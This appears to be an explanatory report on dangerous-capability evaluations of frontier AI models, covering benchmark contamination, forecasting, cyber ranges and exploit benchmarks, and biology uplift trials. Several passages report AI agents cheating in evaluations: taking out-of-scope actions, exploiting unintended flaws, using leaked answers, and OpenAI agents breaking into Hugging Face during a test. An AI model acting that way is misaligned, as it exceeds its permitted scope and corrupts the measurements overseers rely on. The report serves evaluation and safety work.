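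The test software has to stay the same too. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support the settings of newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. But a developer that tested an old checkpoint with the old software and a new checkpoint with the new software could mistake a difference of this size for a change in the model. Rerunning the old checkpoint with the new software avoids this problem.

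Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a harmless checkpoint has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Reusing the same tasks makes the checks correlated, because a set that happens to suit the model raises every checkpoint's score. If all ten checks always gave the same result, the chance would stay at 5%, so the true figure is usually between 5% and 40%. But a reused set that happens to be too hard for the model can hide the same ability in all ten checks.

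A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real increases. If harmless checkpoints solve 10% of the tasks on average, an alarm set at 16 solved tasks out of 100 goes off by chance about 4% of the time, and one set at 19 only about 0.5% of the time. A checkpoint that has improved to 18% will set off the lower alarm nearly three times in four, and the higher one less than half the time. It is better to keep the threshold low and repeat the test on new tasks. Two independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will both give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time.

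### Leaked questions

New tasks are also the best protection against contamination, which happens when test questions get into the training data. Someone may publish a test with its answers, and a web crawler collects the page. Other people then discuss individual questions in papers and forums, so removing the original page from the data is not enough. A model that writes synthetic training data may also reproduce questions from its own training. During a run, the score may jump when training reaches the data that contains the answers, which would look like a sudden new ability.

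Developers also deliberately train on published questions. Anthropic originally wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It later corrected the card to say that it had trained on a selection from the combined public training and test questions. The mistake did not affect the reported scores, which came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

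A model with web access can find leaked answers during a test. BrowseComp asks for obscure facts that a model has to find online. Anthropic at first overlooked that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved 11 BrowseComp problems in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The effect can be larger in tests of dangerous abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, and the company suspects the model had memorized old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tests from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6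 Sol, so memorization cannot explain the whole improvement.

Test sets selected by date become outdated when a later model trains on newer data. Unpublished sets last longer if the developer keeps them out of training and doesn't use them too often to choose between checkpoints. A gap between scores on an old public set and a new private one is hard to interpret. If a model solves 60 of 100 public questions and 45 of 100 private ones, the difference is 15 points with a standard error of 7. The private questions may also be harder. Evaluators can check this with an older model that finished training before either set existed. If the older model does equally well on both, leaks probably explain a gap in the newer model's scores.

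### Predicting the finished model

The model in the example has a month of training left, so the developer wants to know what it will be able to do at the end as well as what it can do now. Researchers have studied how to predict later abilities mainly on small open models and harmless tasks, and their results support only limited forecasts.

Some abilities have a precursor that researchers can measure inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines how models learn to copy repeated sequences, using components that attend to the previous token. In all three model families studied, these components formed before the ability appeared. For example, OLMo-2 had the components but not the ability after training on 1 billion tokens, and had the ability by the next public checkpoint, at 21 billion. The researchers knew what to look for because the mechanism of copying is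 well understood, whereas no mechanism for planning a cyberattack is understood as well.

Early test scores can help estimate how capable a pre-trained checkpoint will be after reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k after it. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a success that occurs at least occasionally. But the early score is not an upper limit, since in the same experiments, reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint raised both its pass@32 and its success rate on a single attempt.

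A model's score after supervised fine-tuning can be a poor guide to its score after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared models' average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. Using more fine-tuning examples raised a Mistral model's scores at both stages. It also raised the Qwen3 models' scores before reinforcement learning, but their final scores stayed the same. Repeating the same examples several times sometimes raised the score before reinforcement learning and lowered the final one. A team that ranked checkpoints by their scores after fine-tuning could therefore send the wrong ones to its experts.

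Earlier post-training runs give somewhat better clues. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studies how to predict which individual problems a new run will help a model solve. On two base models, the gains of one existing post-trained checkpoint correlated with those of a new run at 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signals from the base models alone. Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The method also needs an existing post-trained version of the same base model, which is not available for the first run on a new, larger model.

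Once reinforcement learning has begun, engineers can try to forecast the reward by extending its curve. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compared such forecasts with the simple assumption that the reward would stay where it was. A method that combined several fitted curves had an error 20% smaller than the assumption's on one group of 96 runs, but 26% larger on another group of 54. A neural network built to extrapolate learning curves had an error 17% smaller than the assumption's after a fifth of the run and 41% smaller after half. But waiting for half the run uses up much of the time that a forecast was meant to gain, and a higher reward on training tasks may not mean a more dangerous model.

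Behaviour seems even harder to forecast. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) is about models that give way to users who push back, a tendency rather than a capability. Pre-training checkpoints were poor predictors of which questions would make the final model give way most, scoring at most 0.15 on a scale where 1 means a complete match. For OLMo-3, the score rose to 0.53 or 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning, depending on the version, and to more than 0.9 after the next stage. Alignment tests on pre-training checkpoints may therefore reveal little about the model that people will use.

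Some policies rely on such forecasts. Under METR's template, a company must write a safety case before it trains a leading model further, showing that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a threshold without the necessary protections. The case may use test results, transcripts and scaling laws, and a third party must approve it. Because forecasting methods are this weak, the case needs a large safety margin or short steps between tests.

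### When experts take over

At OpenAI, each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a more detailed investigation, called a "deep dive". The group considers all the evidence, so a single high score is not enough to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

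Suppose the automated tests refer 80 out of 100 dangerous models to experts, who recognise 90% of those. The experts would find 72 dangerous models, and even perfect experts would find only 80. Referring too many models is therefore safer than referring too few, as the Frontier Model Forum also suggests. A developer should occasionally send its experts a model that passed the automated tests, because otherwise it would never learn how many dangerous models those tests miss. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests.

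The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three levels of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment checks the model for specific skills whose lack, experts believe, is holding attackers back. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and longer if something needs further investigation. A threat simulation recreates a large part of an attack under safe conditions, for example by having novices attempt a harmless equivalent of the real task with and without the model. The Forum gives no duration for threat simulations, but calls them extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically rather than for every model.

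Anthropic likewise says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Most participants in its human studies of Mythos 5.1 worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic considered representative. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model specialist for 16 hours, a total of 80 hours without counting the time of the specialists or the independent graders.

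Automated tests can use a lot of computing time and still finish quickly. A hundred tasks with 12 attempts each, at two hours per attempt, require 2,400 machine-hours, but with enough machines all the attempts can run at once and finish in an afternoon. Expert studies are harder to speed up, because few people have the necessary skills and each needs time to become familiar with the model.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what a full round of tests costs. For some tests, OpenAI estimates what the model's answers would cost at its API prices, but this excludes the cost of experts, staff and building the test. The companies also don't routinely say how many days their evaluators had with each checkpoint. METR's template gives a company four weeks from the start of its evaluation to confirm that its security is adequate for the model. If it cannot, it must halt frontier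 development until it can.

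## How is the ability to carry out cyberattacks tested?

Cyberattacks are easier to score than help with weapons or attempts at persuasion, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Evaluators typically hide a secret on the target, and software checks whether the model has obtained it. This lets them automate even some very difficult tests. The tests range from short puzzles, to attacks on known software flaws and simulated company networks, to expert-supervised searches for unknown flaws in real products.

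### Short puzzles

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small computer system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its challenges into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

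OpenAI's scores on puzzles of this kind rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By the time OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had retired its internal set of puzzles because models were scoring close to the maximum.

AISI uses its suite of narrow cyber tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task (in human experts' time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, at 80% reliability, was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The time horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold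 at the later one, and AISI says that models since then have exceeded the faster trend. The February estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

Puzzles test one skill at a time. In a talk published as *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI said that puzzles also lack realism, have limited complexity and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders carry out. A real intruder may need to complete dozens of steps in a row, on machines that nobody designed to be solvable.

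### Attacks on known flaws

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. To test whether a model can build one, ExploitBench uses 41 past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the developers' fix.

The benchmark's 16 intermediate results form five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model's program reaches the flawed code, and in the highest, it can run any code. If any of a model's five attempts at a flaw reaches the top result, the model scores 100% on that flaw. Otherwise, its score on the flaw is the number of different results achieved across the five attempts, divided by 16. If a model fully exploited 20 flaws and achieved 8 of the 16 results on each of the other 21, its average score would be (20 × 100 + 21 × 50) / 41,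 or about 74%.

This scoring shows where a model gets stuck. *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, compared nine models. Four could trigger flaws but usually failed to gain any useful control over V8. Four others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gained some control but could rarely extend it beyond V8's own data. Mythos Preview nearly always got past that point and then ran its own code in about 18 of 21 cases. A test that gave credit only for the top result would have hidden most of the difference between the two weaker groups.

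The score also depends on when a model stops working. ExploitBench's instructions forbid the model to give up, and the model can submit any number of versions of its exploit and keep the credit for each result. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare agents that decide when to stop with agents that must continue from a summary of their earlier work. Evaluators who end the test when a model first stops may underestimate its ability because it didn't persist.

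GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% means that it fully exploited each of the 41 flaws in at least one of five attempts. It may still have failed many of those attempts. A model with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would have a 97% chance of exploiting a given flaw at least once in five attempts, and a 27% chance of scoring 100% across all 41.

The second set, which OpenAI built because of its concerns about memorisation, contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this set while using far fewer tokens, and that Astra also found two flaws that V8's maintainers did not know about and used them in an attack. Astra could not have remembered those two flaws from published reports, so they are stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score. But the set has only 20 flaws,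 so each one accounts for five percentage points of the score, and all of them are in the same piece of software.

ExploitGym covers more software than ExploitBench and has a stricter rule for success. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in three areas of software, and OpenAI used an updated version with 869. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into a working exploit, with no credit for partial progress. Another model then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw, so the ExploitBench task that Astra solved with a different flaw would count as a failure. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

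Evaluators need this kind of check because models often take shortcuts. AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym. The version of ExploitGym used for Astra keeps the test environment offline throughout each run. Cheating makes a score hard to interpret, because a model that breaks out of a test has shown real hacking ability, but not the ability the evaluators meant to measure.

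### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers on which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, and evaluators record whether the model finished and how many steps it completed.

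In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps, which is halfway, though counting only finished runs would not have shown this progress. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

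In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The success rate on The Last Ones doubled, but chance could explain a difference of this size. Fisher's exact test shows how easily. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. If they were equally capable, those nine successes would fall at random among the 20 runs, and the probability that the older checkpoint would get three or fewer is

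(10 + 450 + 5,400 + 25,200) / 167,960 = 0.185

The four numbers in brackets count the ways to divide the successes so that the older checkpoint gets zero, one, two or three. The denominator is the number of ways to choose which 9 of the 20 runs succeed. Splits at least this uneven in the other direction are equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. Two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons.

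Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to show whether the checkpoints were equally capable. AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. Comparing the average number of steps would get more information from the same runs.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. If AISI also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower in April, the rise from 0 to 3 successes has a p-value of 0.21 on its own, but combining the two ranges lowers it to about 0.07. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint, about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, from a much stronger version that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing received. The model's name alone did not identify which version evaluators had tested, and some people who argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5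 had relied on results for the early checkpoint.

A developer deciding on safeguards shouldn't wait for a statistically significant difference between checkpoints. The older checkpoint had already finished three runs. If its true success rate was 30%, an attacker making five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route to the target. The model starts on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and AISI gives it only a goal,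 which is to gain administrative control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

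Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Sol and the newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, while Sol failed every time. Even if Sol made only three attempts, the probability that all three failures would be Sol's is 1 in 455 if the two models were equally capable.

However, the range was easier than AISI intended. An error in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's statement that the models therefore began from "a position of assumped compromise". The Last Ones also begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, so neither result shows how well a model can get in from outside.

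### What simulated networks leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is a defender who responds to the attack. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual computers but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out.

A model's success rate could be much lower against active defenders. Suppose defenders have an independent 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Then 0.95^32, or about 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a model that finishes 30% of its runs on the undefended range would succeed about 6% of the time. With a 2% chance per step, it would succeed about 16% of the time. Testers cannot work out the real figure from a range without defenders.

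*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers, provides some separate evidence on evading detection. On 22 short challenges, Astra improved on Sol in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but averaged 52% on evasion against Sol's 51%. AISI's ranges may therefore measure the skills that are improving fastest and leave out evasion, which is improving more slowly. Speed could partly make up for poor evasion, though. The fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a company that reads its alerts only the next morning could be too late to stop the attack.

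Other simplifications made Zero Energy easier to attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the network was also harder to attack in some ways, because it had no real users to trick and none of the outdated systems that companies accumulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that it may have been more secure than many live networks. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations without human help.

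AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The findings are a floor for the models' ability on Zero Energy, but the models might do worse against a network with active defenders.

### Expert-led tests and the Critical designation

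For the hardest tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra widely used software and asked it to find and exploit flaws that nobody knew about. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, copies of itself that worked on parts of the task.

In the first test, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran its own code after 29 hours. An automated check would have recorded this as a complete success, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it did so in another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

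These tests were central to OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did.

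The table compares Astra with Sol on tests for which both have published results.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: attacking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
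| CyScenarioBench: long, multi-stage attacks, average success | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | AISI | No successful runs | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Irregular's results do not fully support OpenAI's conclusion. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in FrontierCyber's top level, "Elite". The setups differed, because Irregular's environments had no access to the public internet. Seven failures are also weak evidence of inability. A model with a 30% chance of solving each challenge would fail all seven about 8% of the time.

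FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are also uncertain, because they are predictions. At least for Astra and Sol, they were a poor guide to which challenges would be hard. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while Sol's scores rose slightly with difficulty, from 14% on Easy to 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard.

One browser and one operating system are few examples for a claim about "many" hardened systems. The flaws that Astra found in Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber broaden the evidence, but much of that software was less well protected. The case under the second condition became stronger in December, when both Astra models took over Zero Energy with only a high-level goal. According to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), the researchers said this supported the Critical designation for both models. The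 router error makes the network an imperfect example of a hardened target. OpenAI was still right not to wait for certainty, because an attacker needs only one important system that the model can break into.

### What a saturated benchmark can still tell a developer

When two models both score 100%, developers can still compare them by the time and money they need. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower. A cheaper attack lets someone with a fixed budget make more attempts or attack more targets. Developers can also reduce the token limit or the number of attempts until scores fall below the maximum again. Lowering Astra's reasoning effort on ExploitBench did not bring its score below the maximum.

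Old benchmarks are still useful for weaker models and early checkpoints, which may not yet reach the maximum score. These benchmarks can also reveal faults in the testing. If a checkpoint fails puzzles that the previous one solved every time, evaluators should find out why before they trust its low scores on harder tests.

New tests are slow to build compared with how quickly models improve. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have more than doubled in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A range just beyond the best model's abilities when work began would be out of date by the time it was ready. AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the network in the next version and to test models starting from outside the network and from inside it.

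## How is help with biological and chemical weapons tested?

Evaluators can have a model carry out an attack in a cyber range, but they can't have it make a biological or chemical weapon. Instead, they test parts of the work, or harmless equivalents, and infer the rest. They combine several kinds of evidence, and the tests closest to the real danger take the longest to run.

| Type of test | What it measures | Can developers repeat it on every checkpoint? |
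|---|---|---|
| Questions on knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting | Whether the model knows what specialists know | Yes, because software scores the answers |
| Agentic biology tasks | Whether the model can finish long design or planning tasks with software tools | Usually, at a higher computing cost |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists find the model's help valuable | No, because developers have to recruit and brief experts |
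| Planning trials | Whether people write better plans with the model | No, because participants may need days and experts must grade the plans |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people do better practical work with the model | No, because a trial can take months |

### Questions and automated tasks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, is the most widely shared set of troubleshooting questions. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find online.

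Human experts scored 22.1% on average, partly because a question can have several correct answers and a response counts only if it includes all of them and nothing else. Suppose each question lists five statements and test-takers judge each one independently. An expert who judges 74% of the statements correctly would get 0.74^5, or 22%, of the questions right, and a model that judges 90% correctly would get 59%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, more than twice the experts' average, but its advantage on any single statement may be much smaller.

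Developers don't always use the whole test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for the 107 of 279 questions that don't need images. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107 questions.

The VCT is most useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. A model that scores much lower than the experts probably can't replace their advice, but a high score shows only that a model can answer questions an expert has already put into words. Anthropic counts any score at or above the experts' average as notable, and TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 above that average, at 48%. The test can therefore no longer rule out much for the most capable models, but it is still useful for early checkpoints and smaller models.

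Outside evaluators can run question sets on unfinished models too. SecureBio tested one of a model's two pre-release checkpoints on the VCT and three other sets, and the checkpoint got the highest VCT score SecureBio had seen. On two of the other sets, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but they refused 35% to 90% of the questions. Leaving out refusals makes these comparisons unreliable. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets half of the other ten right, the standard error of its score is 16 percentage points. The questions it answers may also be easier than the ones it refuses.

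In agentic tasks, the model does more of the work itself. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks in which the model designs a complex process from beginning to end. It considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic also tests whether a model can design DNA that would pass suppliers' safety screening and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all five of this test's criteria for only one of ten targets.

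Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work biologically. The automatic marking may reject some valid designs and accept others that would fail. Software can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it can't grow a virus, so a high score in biology is weaker evidence than a high score in hacking.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials test what people can do with a model's help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran with groups of 8 to 10 people before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps.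 The institute listed no human uplift trials for the other six companies it compared.

Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 advised novices more effectively than earlier models in Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic released the model with stronger protections because the company could no longer rule out that it would significantly help people with a basic scientific education.

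Small groups can give only a rough estimate of uplift. Suppose nine people without the model average 30 points, nine with it average 45, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20. The uplift ratio is 1.5, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of 9.4 points, so chance could explain it. A better plan also may not improve someone's chance of carrying it out, because they may know every step and still lack the practical skill for one of them.

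Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants were 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

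The five tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used a model.

The main result was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with a model did so (5.2%), compared with five people without one (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without.

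After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to an AI model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. If 10% of novices would succeed without an AI model, the central estimate is that 14% would succeed with one, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. They put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%.

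### Why high test scores and a null result are compatible

Part of the explanation is that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, leaving only nine successes to compare. They calculated that if access to a model had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If access had tripled the odds, the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

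Progress on the intermediate steps suggests that the models did help. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with a model completed the step. People with a model also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The models seem to have helped novices get started and make more progress, but not to have helped many more of them finish within eight weeks.

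The VCT and the trial also measure different things. Experts write the VCT's questions, supplying the relevant facts in the right technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Many VCT questions include an image, but 40% of the participants with access to a model never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can demonstrate manual techniques.

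A second study helps to separate these explanations. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks that they could do entirely at a computer. Those with a model got just over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper reports a 4.16-fold improvement, but this appears to be a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The assisted novices often did about as well as the models alone, so they could extract most of the models' knowledge when the question was already written down.

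The same study found no benefit on a long virology task, where novices scored 0.534 with a model and 0.582 without. Models therefore don't always help novices much, even with computer-based work. The two studies suggest that models help novices most with short, well-defined problems, and less when novices have to define the problem or do the work by hand.

### What the trial can't settle about later models

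Participants in the laboratory trial began with models available in June 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Later models score higher on biology tests and may make fewer of the errors that hindered participants in the DNA task. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific models that make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences. People are also getting more practice with models. Trial participants had four hours of training, and those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

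For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial may also overstate some of the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

Developers can't solve this problem by repeating the trial on each checkpoint, because it takes too long. The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released newer models. More participants would have made the result more precise, but not more current. Developers can instead run a large trial occasionally and use it to calibrate quicker tests. If one of the automated scores had tracked novices' success in the laboratory across several generations of models, it would be better evidence about the next checkpoint.

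### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic distinguishes two dangers that call for different evidence. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

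Trials with novices are mainly relevant to CB-1. They may understate the risk under CB-2, because experts can spot a model's mistakes and use the rest of its advice. In Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, the model gave optimistic plans, guessed at some figures and made errors of scale, but it readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward.

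Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it has CB-1 capabilities, though it does not claim to have proved this. It already treated earlier, generally weaker models this way, and the automated scores also suggest that Mythos 5.1 has these capabilities.

The case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends more on human judgement. Experts rated the uplift in each scenario from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts in the world could provide. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. No expert in these exercises has given any model a 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was poorly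 calibrated, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

The 16-hour exercise in which biologists worked with language-model experts gives some evidence in the other direction. Five teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

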